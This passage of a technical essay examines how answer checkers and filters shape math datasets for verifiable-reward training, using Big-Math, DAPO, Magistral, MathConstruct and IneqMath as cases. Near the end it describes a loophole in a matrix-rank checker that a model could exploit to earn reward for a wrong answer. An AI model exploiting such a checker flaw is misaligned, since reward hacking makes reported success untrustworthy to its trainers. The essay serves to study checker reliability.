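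The training data also seems to matter, because Huang, Zeng and colleagues got good results with the same verifier, general-verifier. When they trained on Skywork-OR1, adding it to Math-Verify raised the average score from 58.7 to 60.6. The two studies aren't directly comparable, because Huang, Zeng and colleagues used a different base model and ran general-verifier only on answers that Math-Verify had rejected.

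The comparison on Principia data also gives GPT-OSS-120B an advantage, because it wrote the training problems, supplied their reference answers by majority vote, and graded the most successful run. A checker from another developer might agree with those reference answers less often, including when they are wrong. The mathematical-object tests come from existing benchmarks and were graded by o3, so the gain there is not just a result of GPT-OSS-120B's grading matching its own reference answers. But the gap between checkers might be a different size on problems written and solved by people.

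These results suggest that the usual exclusions are sensible for a builder who has only a rule-based checker. Training on DeepScaleR was far better than training on Principia when Math-Verify checked the answers, but Principia was slightly better overall when GPT-OSS-120B checked them. Using GPT-OSS-120B takes much more compute, because each training step in this experiment produced 8,192 solutions for a model with about 120 billion parameters to check, whereas Math-Verify is a short program.

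### Making answers shorter, or making them integers

Many dataset builders keep the rule-based checker and change the answers instead. Li and colleagues remove every problem whose reference answer is longer than 20 characters. They explain that some answers are sentences, and exact string matching treats a small change in wording as a different answer.

If the limit counts characters of LaTeX, the form in which these datasets normally store formulas, it removes much more than sentences. The commands that open and close a standard LaTeX matrix take 28 characters before any entries, so no matrix written that way can pass. The solution set (−∞, −3) ∪ (3, +∞) takes 27 and fails too, while the word "odd" passes. The rule also treats equal answers differently. In the diagonals problem, the reference answer in textbook notation takes five characters and passes, but the same number written as n(n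 − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)/24 takes 27 and fails.

ByteDance rewrote questions for its DAPO problems so that the answers would be integers, which are easy to parse (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025, *DAPO*). A language model extracted the form of the original answer, reworded the question to ask for an integer computed from that answer, and solved the new version. For example, if the original answer had the form (a + √b)/c, the new question would ask for a + b + c.

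In their worked example, the original problem is to find the smallest possible x given x² + y² − 22x − 16y + 113 = 0. The stored answer is 11 − 2√6. The rewritten problem gives the form of the answer as k − m√n, where k, m and n are integers, and the task is to find k + m + n. The new reference answer is 11 + 2 + 6 = 19.

The stored answer, 11 − 2√6, is wrong, however. Completing the square turns the equation into (x − 11)² + (y − 8)² = 72, a circle with centre (11, 8) and radius 6√2. The smallest x is 11 − 6√2, which is about 2.5, while the stored answer is about 6.1. By luck, the rewritten problem still has the right reference answer, because 11 + 6 + 2 is also 19.

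As this coincidence shows, different answers can have the same sum, so a model that made the same slip would get the full reward, even though an algebraic checker with the correct reference would have caught it. The rewritten question can also cause correct work to be marked wrong, because it omits the condition that n must have no square factor. 11 − √72 fits the stated form with m = 1 and n = 72, so a model that left its answer like that would add 11, 1 and 72, answer 84 and get no reward. AIME questions usually prevent this by including the condition.

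Rewriting a problem also tells the solver what form the answer takes, which can rule out some mistakes. Still, it keeps problems that a filter for integer answers would delete, and it preserves most of the mathematical work. It suits answers made of a few whole numbers in a fixed form. There is no obvious way to do the same for an unknown function or an infinite product, and stating the answer's form in the question could give away much of the solution.

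### When a solved problem looks unsolved

A missed answer can do further harm when a pipeline uses the checker to estimate difficulty. A solve-rate filter samples several solutions to each problem from a model, counts how many match the reference answer, and keeps or removes the problem based on that count. Li and colleagues sampled five solutions per problem from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and removed problems with five matches or none. This filter and their others cut about a million candidate problems to 62,000.

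Researchers use such a filter because training compares each solution's reward with the group's average, so the model learns nothing from a problem when every solution gets the same reward. Yu and colleagues therefore apply the same test at each training step, replacing any problem whose solutions are all right or all wrong.

The filter can't distinguish a problem the model failed to solve from one it solved but the checker marked wrong. For example, the reference answer to the generating function problem begins with four English words. If Math-Verify rejects every response because of those words, five correct solutions produce a solve rate of zero, and the filter removes the problem as too hard.

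If misses were independent, a checker that misses one correct answer in ten would miss five in a row only once in 100,000 times. But the reference answer is often the cause, so misses recur on the same problem. They appear to cluster this way in the counts from Xu and colleagues, where 87,000 missed answers came from about 40,000 problems, or 2.2 per affected problem. Random misses at a rate of 10% would give about 1.2.

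Checker errors also make up a growing share of the "too hard" group as models improve. Suppose a model always solves 1,000 problems and never solves another 100. If the checker can't recognise the correct answers to 50 of the solved problems, 150 problems will appear unsolved, and a third of them will be checker errors. If a stronger model also solves 50 of the hard problems and the checker accepts those answers, 100 problems will appear unsolved, and half of them will be checker errors.

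Rejecting correct answers inconsistently has the opposite effect. If a model solves a problem in all five attempts but writes the answer as an interval three times and as an inequality twice, the checker may accept only the three intervals. The filter then keeps an easy problem because it appears moderately difficult, and training rewards the model for using interval notation.

Xu and colleagues measured the first of these effects in training, using 5,000 Big-Math problems with low solve rates and sampling eight solutions to each. Early in training, Prime Verifier rejected all eight solutions for 50% of the problems in a batch, while the language-model judges did so for only 35%. Nearly a third of the problems that Prime Verifier counted as unsolved therefore had at least one correct solution. By the end of training, it had rejected a correct answer at least once on 46.7% of the problems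 for Qwen2.5-7B, and on 50.5% for the math-specialised version of the model.

These figures are probably higher than they would be for a whole dataset, because the problems were chosen for their low solve rates, and problems with uncheckable answers tend to have low solve rates. But pipelines for finding hard problems routinely use the same selection.

An agreement filter can cause a similar loss. It removes a problem when the answer that most samples give differs from the reference answer, on the assumption that the reference is wrong. *Magistral* uses a rule of this kind. Some reference answers are wrong, as the DAPO example shows, but the filter can also remove problems with correct ones. If a model consistently answers k < −5 and the reference is (−∞, −5), a checker that can't match the two will cause the filter to discard the problem.

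Agreement is hard to establish even without a reference answer. Aggarwal and colleagues had GPT-OSS-120B answer each of their new problems eight times, planning to use the majority answer as the reference. To decide which answers were the same, they had the model compare every pair. Its judgments were sometimes inconsistent, matching answer A with B and B with C, but not A with C. The team kept a match only if enough of the other answers supported it, then required at least five of the eight to agree. A rule-based checker could count five versions of the same product, each written with a different index letter, as five different answers and find no majority.

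Solve-rate and agreement filters therefore probably remove a disproportionate number of problems whose answers are intervals, sets, long formulas or phrases, even though neither filter directly selects for answer form. This is an inference from how the filters work. Xu and colleagues measured solutions sampled during training, and nobody has published a count of the problems that a released dataset lost in this way. A dataset builder who had kept the sampled solutions could count them by running a model-based checker on the solutions to every problem with a solve rate of zero.

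## How many competition problems survive, and which kinds

Big-Math shows most clearly how much these filters remove together, because Albalak and colleagues report the size of each source before and after filtering. Nine sources supplied 643,374 problems. The finished dataset has 251,122, but 47,010 of those are multiple-choice questions that a language model reworded. The other 204,112 are 32% of the problems supplied, which is the overall survival rate.

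| Source | Contents | Before | After | Survival rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cn_k12 | Chinese school exams | 276,554 | 63,609 | 23% |
| Orca-Math | Synthetic grade-school problems | 153,314 | 83,215 | 54% |
| olympiads | International competitions | 150,563 | 33,485 | 22% |
| AoPS forum | Competition problems from the Art of Problem Solving forum | 30,192 | 5,740 | 19% |
| MATH | Competition problems | 12,000 | 9,257 | 77% |
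| GSM8K | Grade-school word problems | 7,473 | 3,254 | 44% |
| HARP | US competitions, short answers only | 4,780 | 2,996 | 63% |
| Omni-MATH | Olympiad-level problems | 4,428 | 2,478 | 56% |
| amc_aime | US competitions | 4,070 | 78 | 2% |

Six of these sources contain competition problems. Together they shrank from 206,033 problems to 54,034, a survival rate of 26%, compared with 34% for the three sources of school problems.

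Survival rates for competition sources range from 2% to 77%, and much of this spread reflects how the sources reached Big-Math. MATH, HARP and Omni-MATH kept 69% of their problems. They already stored an answer to each problem, so their builders had probably set most proofs aside, and Albalak and colleagues exempted these three sources from the solve-rate filter. The olympiads, AoPS forum and amc_aime sets, which came from NuminaMath and had to pass every filter, kept 21%. Omni-MATH's higher rate is therefore not evidence that its problems are naturally easier to check than those in the olympiads set.

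Some problems were removed for reasons unrelated to checking answers. About half of GSM8K's problems also appear elsewhere in the collection, mainly in Orca-Math, which probably explains most of GSM8K's losses. HARP lost 625 problems because they contained code for drawing a figure.

### What removed the problems

The first stage of filtering, applied to each source separately, cut the collection from 643,374 problems to 463,426. Nearly all of the 179,948 lost problems came from NuminaMath, which went through two steps at this stage. One step removed near-duplicates. The other, the boxed-answer rule, removed proofs without a box, so the later proof filter's count doesn't include them. Albalak and colleagues don't give separate totals for the two steps.

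The form filters then ran on the remaining problems. The table shows how many problems each of the three largest filters matched. A problem can be counted in more than one column.

| Source | Multiple choice | Multi-part | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| cn_k12 | 96,804 | 38,625 | 5,233 |
| Orca-Math | 1,277 | 18,375 | 5 |
| olympiads | 12,688 | 22,116 | 30,357 |
| AoPS forum | 1,665 | 3,162 | 4,608 |
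| amc_aime | 2,962 | 1,274 | 66 |
| All nine sources | 117,018 | 87,984 | 40,509 |

Across the collection, the multiple-choice filter matched almost three times as many problems as the proof filter, but 83% of the multiple-choice matches were Chinese exam questions. In the olympiads and AoPS forum sets, proofs were the largest category, and the olympiads set contained three-quarters of all the proofs.

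The true number of olympiad proofs is probably well above 30,357. The olympiads set lost 117,078 problems. At most 53,102 of them matched a form filter or the filter for semantic duplicates (problems that repeat another with, for example, different numbers), so at least 63,976 were lost for other reasons. Some were near-duplicates, some didn't have exactly one boxed answer, and some had a reference answer that neither of two Llama models ever matched. If a quarter of these were proofs, the olympiads set originally contained about 46,000 proofs.

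By the same calculation, at least 16,599 of the AoPS forum's 24,452 lost problems matched none of these filters. Proofs may be especially common among them because NuminaMath's rule for forum problems could admit proofs without a boxed answer.

### Why the counts don't add up

Subtracting a source's filter matches from its original size does not give the number of problems that survive. GSM8K has 7,999 filter matches, more than its 7,473 problems, yet 3,254 of its problems survive. Most of the matches are semantic duplicates. If the filter keeps one copy from each group of duplicates, the match count may include copies that stayed in the dataset.

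Duplicates don't explain the figures for MATH. The multi-part filter alone matched 2,885 of the 12,000 MATH problems. Removing them all would leave 9,115, but the finished dataset contains 9,257 problems from MATH. Either some matched problems stayed in, or the two counts used different versions of MATH.

An appendix to the paper gives separate counts for the regular expressions and the language-model classifier, which raise further doubts. In the olympiads set, the expressions matched 13,509 multi-part problems and the classifier matched 6,981. Even with no overlap, these add up to only 20,490, less than the main count of 22,116. The expressions also marked 4,615 olympiad problems as yes/no questions, while the classifier marked none. If the classifier had the recall of over 98% that Albalak and colleagues required, nearly all of those 4,615 matches would have to be mistakes.

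The proof counts are more consistent. The expressions matched 23,210 olympiad problems and the classifier matched 30,315. The combined count is 30,357, so 23,168 problems matched both. The two versions also agree on 93,016 of the 96,804 multiple-choice matches in cn_k12. So the broad pattern, with proofs concentrated in competitions and multiple choice in school exams, doesn't depend on which version is more accurate.

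### Form and difficulty in *Magistral*

*Magistral* separates the effects of format and difficulty more clearly because it reports how many problems remained after each stage. Mistral started with about 699,000 mathematics problems. Format filtering left 501,000, and difficulty filtering then left 38,000.

The format stage therefore removed 28% of the problems (198,000), and the difficulty stage removed 92% of the rest (463,000). The format stage removed some of its 198,000 because they were incomplete or had inaccurate answers, not because of their form. But it would have removed more problems if Mistral had deleted multiple-choice questions instead of rewording them.

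Form filters removed a larger share of problems in Big-Math than in *Magistral*. Of the 463,426 problems that remained after Big-Math's first stage, at least 205,955 (44%) matched a form filter, excluding every match that could be only a semantic duplicate. Much of the difference could come from the multiple-choice questions.

Relaxing *Magistral*'s difficulty limits would therefore enlarge the dataset more than readmitting every problem removed at the format stage. But the number of problems removed there is weak evidence of how the mix of problems changes.

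### How uneven survival changes the mix

Suppose type i makes up a share sᵢ of the original collection and has survival rate rᵢ. Its share of the filtered dataset is

sᵢ′ = sᵢrᵢ / (s₁r₁ + s₂r₂ + … + sₙrₙ)

The denominator is the overall survival rate. The formula is Bayes' rule again, using the chance of passing every filter instead of the chance of being checkable. If no problems of a type survive, its final share is zero, however common it was at the start.

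Applying the formula to Big-Math's sources, before adding the reworded questions, gives the following shares.

| Source | Share before | Survival rate | Product | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orca-Math | 23.8% | 54.3% | 12.9% | 40.8% |
| cn_k12 | 43.0% | 23.0% | 9.9% | 31.2% |
| olympiads | 23.4% | 22.2% | 5.2% | 16.4% |
| Other six sources | 9.8% | 37.8% | 3.7% | 11.7% |

The products add up to the overall survival rate of 31.7%, and dividing each product by that total gives the final share. Orca-Math and the olympiads set started out almost the same size, but after filtering, about five synthetic school problems remained for every two olympiad problems.

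Form filters explain only part of this shift. The number of olympiad problems that reached these filters was at least the total of matches and survivors, and at most the size of the original set. If the filters removed every problem they matched, 39% to 65% of the olympiad problems that reached them passed, compared with 76% to 83% for Orca-Math. Orca-Math's pass rate at this stage was therefore 1.2 to 2.1 times that of the olympiads set, while its overall survival rate was 2.4 times as high.

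The solve-rate filter probably contributed to the rest of the gap. It kept a NuminaMath problem only if Llama-3.1-8B or Llama-3.1-405B reached the reference answer at least once. Grade-school problems pass this test easily. Albalak and colleagues acknowledge that the filter very likely removed hard problems with correct answers, so the surviving olympiad problems are probably easier than the final-answer problems in the original set.

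The total shift is therefore a poor measure of bias from requiring closed-form answers. It also includes the effects of difficulty, duplication and how NuminaMath stored its solutions. Measuring the effect of answer form alone would require running only the form filters on the original collection and counting the remaining problems by source.

### The multiple-choice questions that came back

Rewording multiple-choice questions recovers some of the lost problems. Albalak and colleagues started with about 117,000 questions matched as multiple-choice, and 88,983 passed the language model's checks after rewording. They then kept only the questions that one of the Llama models solved at least once and that the smaller model didn't solve every time. This left 48,698 questions, which the usual filters reduced to 47,010.

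The process recovered 40% of the original matches and removed almost as many questions for difficulty or doubtful answers as it kept. A reworded question that neither model could solve might have been a good hard problem, or it might have had a wrong reference answer, and Albalak and colleagues could not tell these cases apart.

Rewording recovered 71% of the olympiad questions and 63% of those from amc_aime, but only 36% of the Chinese exam questions. The amc_aime set kept only 78 problems in their original form, but adding 1,878 reworded ones raised its effective survival rate from 2% to 48%. Most of its apparent loss came from the answer options, which a language model could remove.

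In MATH and Orca-Math, by contrast, the filters matched 1,124 and 1,277 questions as multiple choice, but the recovery process restored only 48 and 1 of them, respectively. The most likely explanation is that few of the matches were really multiple choice, because the first step in rewording asks the model to confirm the format. If so, the filters mistakenly removed many ordinary final-answer problems from these sources, and the recovery process could not restore them.

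Adding all the reworded questions lowers Orca-Math's share of Big-Math from 41% to 33%. The olympiad share rises only from 16.4% to 16.9%, because three-quarters of the recovered questions are from cn_k12. There was no comparable process for recovering proofs.

### Which subjects remain

Albalak and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini, a small language model from OpenAI, assign the problems in the finished dataset to 14 broad domains. About 84,000, or a third, are everyday word problems, and Orca-Math supplies nearly 67,000 of them. Algebra has about 54,000 problems, geometry 37,000, calculus 11,000, number theory 10,000 and discrete mathematics 8,000. University subjects have far fewer, with about 130 in abstract algebra and 110 in differential equations.

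Geometry makes up 27% of the surviving olympiad problems and discrete mathematics 10%, compared with 4% and 0.1% of the school problems in Orca-Math. Changing the mix of sources therefore changes the mix of subjects, even if filtering doesn't affect the mix of subjects within a source.

The domain counts and original source sizes give a rough estimate of this effect. If each source had the same mix of subjects before filtering as after, word problems would have made up about 27% of the original collection and discrete mathematics 4.4%. In the filtered dataset, before adding the reworded questions, the shares are 39% and 3.2%. Uneven survival of the sources alone would have increased the share of word problems by almost half and reduced the share of discrete mathematics by about a quarter.

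The supposition may well be wrong. For example, a filter that removes proofs could remove more number theory than calculus from the same olympiad collection, because number theory problems may require proofs more often. Albalak and colleagues published domain counts only for the finished dataset, so readers can't tell whether this happened. Classifying a random sample of the removed problems by subject would be enough to test the supposition.

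A second classification, also labeled by GPT-4o-mini, makes the dataset look much more advanced. It uses the American Mathematical Society's subject headings, which were designed for research papers. Under this scheme, Albalak and colleagues report around 10,000 problems on ordinary differential equations, field theory and optimal control, but the first scheme puts only about 110 under differential equations.

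The first result is easier to believe. The largest category in the second scheme is operations research, but when Albalak and colleagues inspected it, they found mostly everyday applications of algebra, geometry and statistics, such as the problem about the bookseller's profit. A classifier that must assign a research heading to every school problem will produce advanced labels even if the dataset contains no advanced mathematics. The range of labels in the second scheme is therefore weak evidence that Big-Math covers university mathematics.

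### How hard the remaining problems are

Most of Big-Math's problems are either very easy or very hard for Llama-3.1-8B. Albalak and colleagues had the model attempt each problem 64 times. It succeeded more than 80% of the time on 29% of the problems, and less than 20% of the time on 37%. The easiest problems came mostly from Orca-Math, cn_k12 and MATH, while the model could solve almost none of the problems from HARP or Omni-MATH.

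These figures measure difficulty for one small model from 2024, and a low success rate can also mean that the reference answer is wrong. HARP and Omni-MATH were exempt from the solve-rate filter, so they could keep problems that neither Llama model could solve, which partly explains their extreme difficulty.

He, Liang and colleagues (2026) built *DeepMath-103K* to be harder than existing datasets. They had GPT-4o rate each problem six times using guidelines from Art of Problem Solving, and kept only problems with an average rating of level 5 or above. Among the existing collections they rated, NuminaMath's problems were concentrated at levels 1 to 5. Questions from Math Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site, were spread more evenly and included many more at the higher levels, so they took most of their material from there.

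Their pipeline kept 95,000 of 2,869,000 raw questions, or 3.3%. It removed questions that overlapped with standard tests, fell below level 5, or lacked an answer that a program could check. The team then added 8,000 easier problems from an earlier dataset, for a total of 103,000.

Harder mathematics went through the same kind of selection as easier mathematics, because the last filtering stage selected for form in two ways. GPT-4o discarded question types it judged unsuitable for verification, then rewrote conversational questions to ask for one numerical or symbolic answer. DeepSeek-R1 then solved each remaining problem three times, and the team kept a problem only if a rule-based checker found the same final answer in every solution, including the original one where available.

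Their sample problem, which GPT-4o rated at level 8, asks for the line integral of a vector field around an ellipse, and the answer is 2π. But this is a standard exercise in multivariable calculus. The field is well known, and its anticlockwise integral around any simple loop enclosing its singular point is 2π, so a student who recognises it can answer without calculating anything. A dataset can therefore get high difficulty ratings because its subjects come later in the curriculum, even if the problems need only short arguments.

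### How long the answers are

Aggarwal and colleagues compared the answer lengths of surviving problems in seven widely used post-training datasets, including DeepScaleR, OpenMathReasoning and NuminaMath-1.5. Most answers were between about ten and a few hundred tokens long (tokens are the word fragments that language models process). Many were numbers, multiple-choice options or short pieces of text, and even the longer answers were usually not complex mathematical objects.

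The comparison supports the claim that long formal answers are rare in these datasets, but it can't show how much filtering contributed. Exams and competitions favour short answers because people have to mark them, so few of their answers would be large matrices or piecewise functions even without a filter. Three of the seven datasets also cover subjects beyond mathematics.

Length is also a poor guide to the reasoning a problem requires, as Aggarwal and colleagues point out. In one of Big-Math's sample problems, 100 real numbers in increasing order have a sum of 0, and their absolute values add up to 1. The task is to find the largest possible difference between the 76th and the 16th, write it as a fraction m/n in lowest terms, and give m + n, which is 841.

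A full solution requires both a proof of the upper bound and a construction that attains it, but the three-digit answer includes neither. The positive numbers must add up to 1/2 and the negative ones to −1/2. At least 25 numbers are as large as the 76th, so the 76th is at most 1/50. The first 16 numbers are no larger than the 16th, so the 16th is at least −1/32. Setting 25 numbers to 1/50, 16 to −1/32 and the rest to 0 reaches both limits, so the maximum difference is 1/50 + 1/32 = 41/800.

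A chart of answer lengths would place this problem beside a one-step multiplication, and it wouldn't show that the problem's author had combined the numerator and denominator to make the answer a whole number. Short answers limit the kinds of result a model has to write down, but not necessarily the mathematics needed to find them.

### How later datasets inherit earlier choices

Most RLVR datasets derive from a few shared sources, so a problem that one builder excludes can be missing from many later datasets. Huang and colleagues traced these sources with a system called ATLAS, which converts each problem's text into a short code and looks for the earliest dataset containing the same code. For rewritten problems, it finds the most similar earlier texts, and a person checks the match. The team added possible sources and repeated the search until less than 1% of the problems remained unmatched.

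The two largest sources of the 1,450,827 entries were cn_k12 (342,217) and olympiads (296,998). These two, the AoPS forum, Orca-Math and two synthetic sets that are also part of NuminaMath account for about 76% of the total. NuminaMath-1.5 alone has about 896,000 entries, while most of the RLVR datasets in the study have between 17,000 and 220,000.

The total of 1.45 million includes upstream collections such as NuminaMath-1.5 as well as datasets made for RLVR, so it is not a count of problems used in RLVR training. It may include many proofs that every RLVR dataset left out.

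Even dataset builders who return to the original source, where the missing problems are still available, may apply a similar filter. *AceReason-Nemotron*, for example, draws partly on DeepScaleR, already a selection of about 40,000 problems, and partly on NuminaMath, from which it removes proof problems.

Repeating the same filter has no further effect, because the problems that passed once will pass again. A different filter can make the skew worse. Suppose 90% of problems with integer answers pass the first filter but only 50% of those with interval answers do. This raises the ratio of integer to interval answers by a factor of 1.8. If a later dataset builder adds a different rule that favours integers to the same degree, the ratio rises by a factor of 3.24 in total.

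Later datasets can also reuse repairs made to earlier ones. Eurus-2-RL-Data, an early RLVR dataset, includes many of NuminaMath's multiple-choice questions rewritten without the options, and Huang and colleagues found that many later datasets reused these versions. If someone converted NuminaMath's proofs into checkable problems, later datasets might reuse those just as widely.

ATLAS identifies where problems came from, but not which kinds failed to reach each dataset. It labels sources with broad types such as competition, forum and word problem, and doesn't separate proofs from final-answer problems. So the claim that later datasets lack proofs because earlier ones did is an inference from the datasets' shared sources and their builders' stated rules. Some builders would have removed proofs even if the earlier datasets had included them.

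Zhiwei He and colleagues show that dataset builders can find new problems if they look beyond the usual sources. They compared their dataset with five others, counting two problems as the same if their texts were almost identical. About 83,000 of their 103,000 problems appeared in none of the others. By contrast, only about 4,000 of the 129,000 problems in ORZ-129K, one of the five, were unique to it. But the new problems also had to have a single checkable answer, so they are new mostly in their subjects and sources rather than in the kind of answer they require.

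## Problems with many correct answers

Many construction problems, such as writing 1 as a sum of four different fractions, have several correct answers that a program can test directly. So do many problems that ask for a counterexample to a general claim or for a witness, an object that proves that something exists.

### Two ways to check a colouring

One problem with several correct answers is to colour each of the numbers 1 to 8 red or blue so that no three equally spaced numbers, such as 2, 5 and 8, share a colour. The reference answer might be RRBBRRBB, while a model answers RBRBBRBR.

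An equality check compares the model's answer with the reference answer, so it rejects this colouring, which differs from the reference at 2, 3, 5 and 8. Even a perfect model-based equivalence checker would reject it, because the two answers aren't equivalent.

A property check tests whether the object satisfies the conditions in the question, without using the reference answer. Here the program checks that the answer is eight letters, each R or B, and that none of the 12 equally spaced triples is all one colour. The model's answer passes because neither its red numbers (1, 3, 6 and 8) nor its blue numbers (2, 4, 5 and 7) contain such a triple. The reference answer also passes. RBRBRBRB fails because 1, 3 and 5 are all red. Only 6 of the 256 colourings pass, so a random guess succeeds about 2% of the time.

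*MathConstruct* (Balunović, Dekoninck et al., 2025) is a benchmark of 121 competition problems that checks whether each answer has the required properties. It defines a construction problem as a triple (P, θ, V_θ), where P is a statement containing symbols, θ gives their values, and the function V_θ returns 1 if an object meets the conditions and 0 otherwise.

In one of their problems, P is to find an n × n matrix with zeros on the main diagonal, positive numbers everywhere else, and rank at most 3, which means that every row is a combination of the same three rows. θ sets n to 10. Any ten different numbers a₁, …, a₁₀ give a solution, with (aᵢ − aⱼ)² in row i and column j. The entry expands to aᵢ² − 2aᵢaⱼ + aⱼ², and each of the three terms adds at most 1 to the rank. There are infinitely many correct matrices, so a dataset builder couldn't store them all, but V_θ only has to check the size,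 the diagonal, the signs and the rank.

Changing θ produces new versions of a problem. The best model in the original tests, o3-mini, averaged 60.5% over 455 versions but solved every version of only 41.3% of the problems. GPT-5 averaged 82.0% in a September 2025 update.

### Where property checks stop

A property check can show that an object exists, but not that no better one does. The colouring of 1 to 8 proves that such colourings can reach at least 8. Proving that none reaches 9 takes a separate argument or a search through all 512 colourings of 1 to 9, and the number of colourings doubles with each extra number. For the 30 *MathConstruct* problems that originally asked for a maximum or minimum, the model has to produce an object that reaches the known optimum, but it gets no credit for proving that the optimum is correct.

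Storing only the optimal value can remove the hard part of a problem. A problem from the 2022 International Mathematical Olympiad involves filling an n × n board with the numbers 1 to n² and counting "uphill paths", which start at a cell whose number is lower than those of all its neighbours and move to a neighbour with a larger number at each step. The smallest possible count is 2n(n − 1) + 1. Proving that the count can't be lower is easy, because the board has 2n(n − 1) pairs of neighbouring cells, each pair is the last step of at least one path, and the cell containing 1 is a path by itself. The hard part is finding a board that reaches this count. Balunović and colleagues point out that *MathConstruct* requires the board, while in Omni-MATH, one of Big-Math's sources, only the formula is needed. A model can therefore get full marks on the Omni-MATH version without finding such a board.

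Seventeen *MathConstruct* problems originally required a proof that infinitely many objects satisfy some conditions, and the adapted versions require a fixed number of examples instead. *MathConstruct* made the same change to some problems that originally required every solution. One of these now requires 32 pairs of positive whole numbers x < y for which the cube root of 7x² − 13xy + 7y² equals |x − y| + 1. OpenAI's o1 used a pattern in small solutions, where the differences y − x were 6, 12, 20 and 30, all products of consecutive numbers, to derive x = n³ + 4n² + 3n − 1 and y = n³ + 5n² + 6n + 1.

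The checker receives only the 32 pairs, which don't prove that there are infinitely many. If the required answer were the formula instead, a program could substitute it into the equation and expand both sides to confirm that every n gives a solution, although this wouldn't show that there are no others. So a program can check some infinite families, provided that they have a short description it can manipulate.

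Inequalities are harder to grade because one true answer can be weaker than another. For positive a and b, a + b ≥ √(ab) is true, a + b ≥ 2√(ab) is true and stronger, and a + b ≥ 3√(ab) is false. An equality check with 2 as the reference answer rejects the first bound even though it is true. A check for truth alone accepts it, but also accepts a + b ≥ 0, so a model could earn rewards with trivial bounds. Truth is also difficult to check, because although a = b = 1 refutes the third bound, no number of trials can prove the second for every a and b. Zhang, Petrui and colleagues (2025) excluded inequalities from *RealMath*, a benchmark based largely on research papers, because of such difficulties.

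In *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models*, Sheng, Lyu and colleagues (2025) turned inequality proofs into problems with one correct answer, which can be graded with an equality check. Their dataset, IneqMath, includes 1,252 training problems adapted from textbook proofs. In half of them, the model must find the best constant, such as the largest C for which a + b ≥ C√(ab) always holds. In the other half, it must determine which relation holds between two expressions.

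However, the solver no longer needs a proof. Setting a = b = 1 suggests C = 2. In one of the relation problems, a, b and c are positive numbers with abc = 1, and the task is to compare (b + c)/√a + (c + a)/√b + (a + b)/√c with √a + √b + √c + 3. At a = b = c = 1, both sides are 6. At a = 4, b = 1 and c = 1/4, the left side is 14.875 and the right side is 6.5. These two trials are enough to show that if one relation always holds, it must be ≥.

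Models do seem to rely on such shortcuts. Sheng and colleagues found that about 60% of solutions, averaged over the models they tested, drew a general conclusion from particular values without justification. They used language models to judge each solution's answer and reasoning. Grok 3 mini answered 71.5% of the 200 test problems correctly, but only 6.0% of its solutions passed every judge. The figures for o3 were 37.0% and 21.0%. A limit of 10,000 tokens per response lowered some models' scores, and o3 passed on about 31% of problems with a higher limit. GPT-5 later scored 66.5% for answers and 47.0% for complete solutions.

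A formal proof in Lean, a language in which a program can check every step, would settle whether a proposed bound is true. The IneqMath project page reports that the best prover tested proved only 14.0% of the problems, with 32 attempts at each. *IneqAgent* (2026), which combines Lean with symbolic computation, proved 68 problems on another inequality benchmark, LitIneq, compared with 55 for the strongest rival system. Better provers would let a trainer accept any bound the model can prove and give larger rewards for stronger ones, though someone would still have to decide how much larger.

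### Training on counterexamples

Lean can also remove the need to write a new checker for every problem. In *Learning to Disprove*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models to find counterexamples and prove in Lean that they work, so the same program checks every solution.

One training dataset consists of problems made by deleting hypotheses from theorems. For example, the theorem that every prime greater than 2 is odd becomes false without "greater than 2", and the task is to find the counterexample, 2. In general, deleting H₁ from a theorem with hypotheses H₁ and H₂ and conclusion C gives the task of finding an x for which H₂(x) is true and C(x) is false. About 322,000 theorems produced 575,000 tasks. Some of these have no solution, because a theorem may still be true without the deleted hypothesis.

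One model proposes a counterexample and a second writes the Lean proofs. A proof that solves the task earns 0.8. The second model can earn another 0.2 by proving that some object violates the deleted hypothesis, as every real counterexample must. In the example, the number 1 would earn only this smaller reward, because it isn't greater than 2 but also isn't prime. The smaller reward gives the models some feedback on tasks they can't yet solve. The team used the rewards as weights when fine-tuning both models on their own successful attempts, and repeated the process for 56 rounds.

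With one attempt per problem, the trained models solved about 49% of the validation tasks, compared with 43% for models rewarded only for the main proof. They also solved 222 of 1,058 problems adapted from counterexample textbooks, while the best existing prover solved 127.

Most of the gain came from writing better proofs. The untrained pair solved 26.2% of the validation tasks. Pairing the trained proposer with the untrained prover raised this to 30.9%, while pairing the trained prover with the untrained proposer raised it to 47.2%. The experiment is therefore better evidence that models can learn to prove existence claims than that they can learn to find counterexamples. A flaw in the reward may have held the proposer back. Lean confirms that a counterexample exists, but the proof may use a different one from the proposer's, so a useless proposal can still earn the full reward. All three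 of the paper's benchmarks involve counterexamples, so they don't show whether the training helps with other mathematics.

Lean also can't check whether a task states the intended problem. In one example from an earlier draft of the paper, the counterexample needed a sequence with x(14) = 523, but the task required x(14) ≠ 523. A sequence with x(14) = 0 met the stated conditions, and the draft labelled it correct. The team has since corrected the example.

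### What each checker costs

Outside Lean, a construction problem usually needs its own code to check answers. For each problem in *MathConstruct*, the team wrote a property check, a general solution, unit tests and instructions for formatting the answer. A second person then reviewed the problem. The team also wrote a parser for lists, matrices and formulas, and gave models up to two chances to fix answers that the parser couldn't read. Allowing these corrections raised o3-mini's accuracy by 15 points. RLVR training normally offers no second chance, so a correct construction in the wrong format would receive no reward.

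Despite this care, the set still contained mistakes. In September 2025, Balunović and colleagues dropped five problems and corrected the checkers for five more, together about 8% of the set. They had also found in early experiments that language models couldn't write correct checkers, but those models dated from early 2025 or before, so this may no longer be true.

A checker can also have loopholes. The published code for the matrix problem calculates rank with NumPy, which by default treats singular values that are tiny compared with the largest as zero. Suppose a model puts 1 everywhere off the diagonal, except for 10¹⁸ in row 1, column 2 and in row 2, column 1. The matrix has rank 10, but NumPy should report 2, so the checker would accept it. This hardly matters in a benchmark if no model tries it, but training would reinforce the trick if a model found it by chance. Exact arithmetic would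 close this loophole.

A dataset builder can use one equality checker for every problem with a closed-form answer, so adding another takes almost no work. Construction problems each need their own checker. Balunović and colleagues read about 3,500 competition problems and selected 158, or 4.5%, as possible construction problems. At the same rate, the 150,563 olympiad problems collected for Big-Math would include about 6,800. If each checker took four hours to write and review, which is only a guess, the work would take one person about 15 years. That would be a major project, although a large laboratory could afford it.

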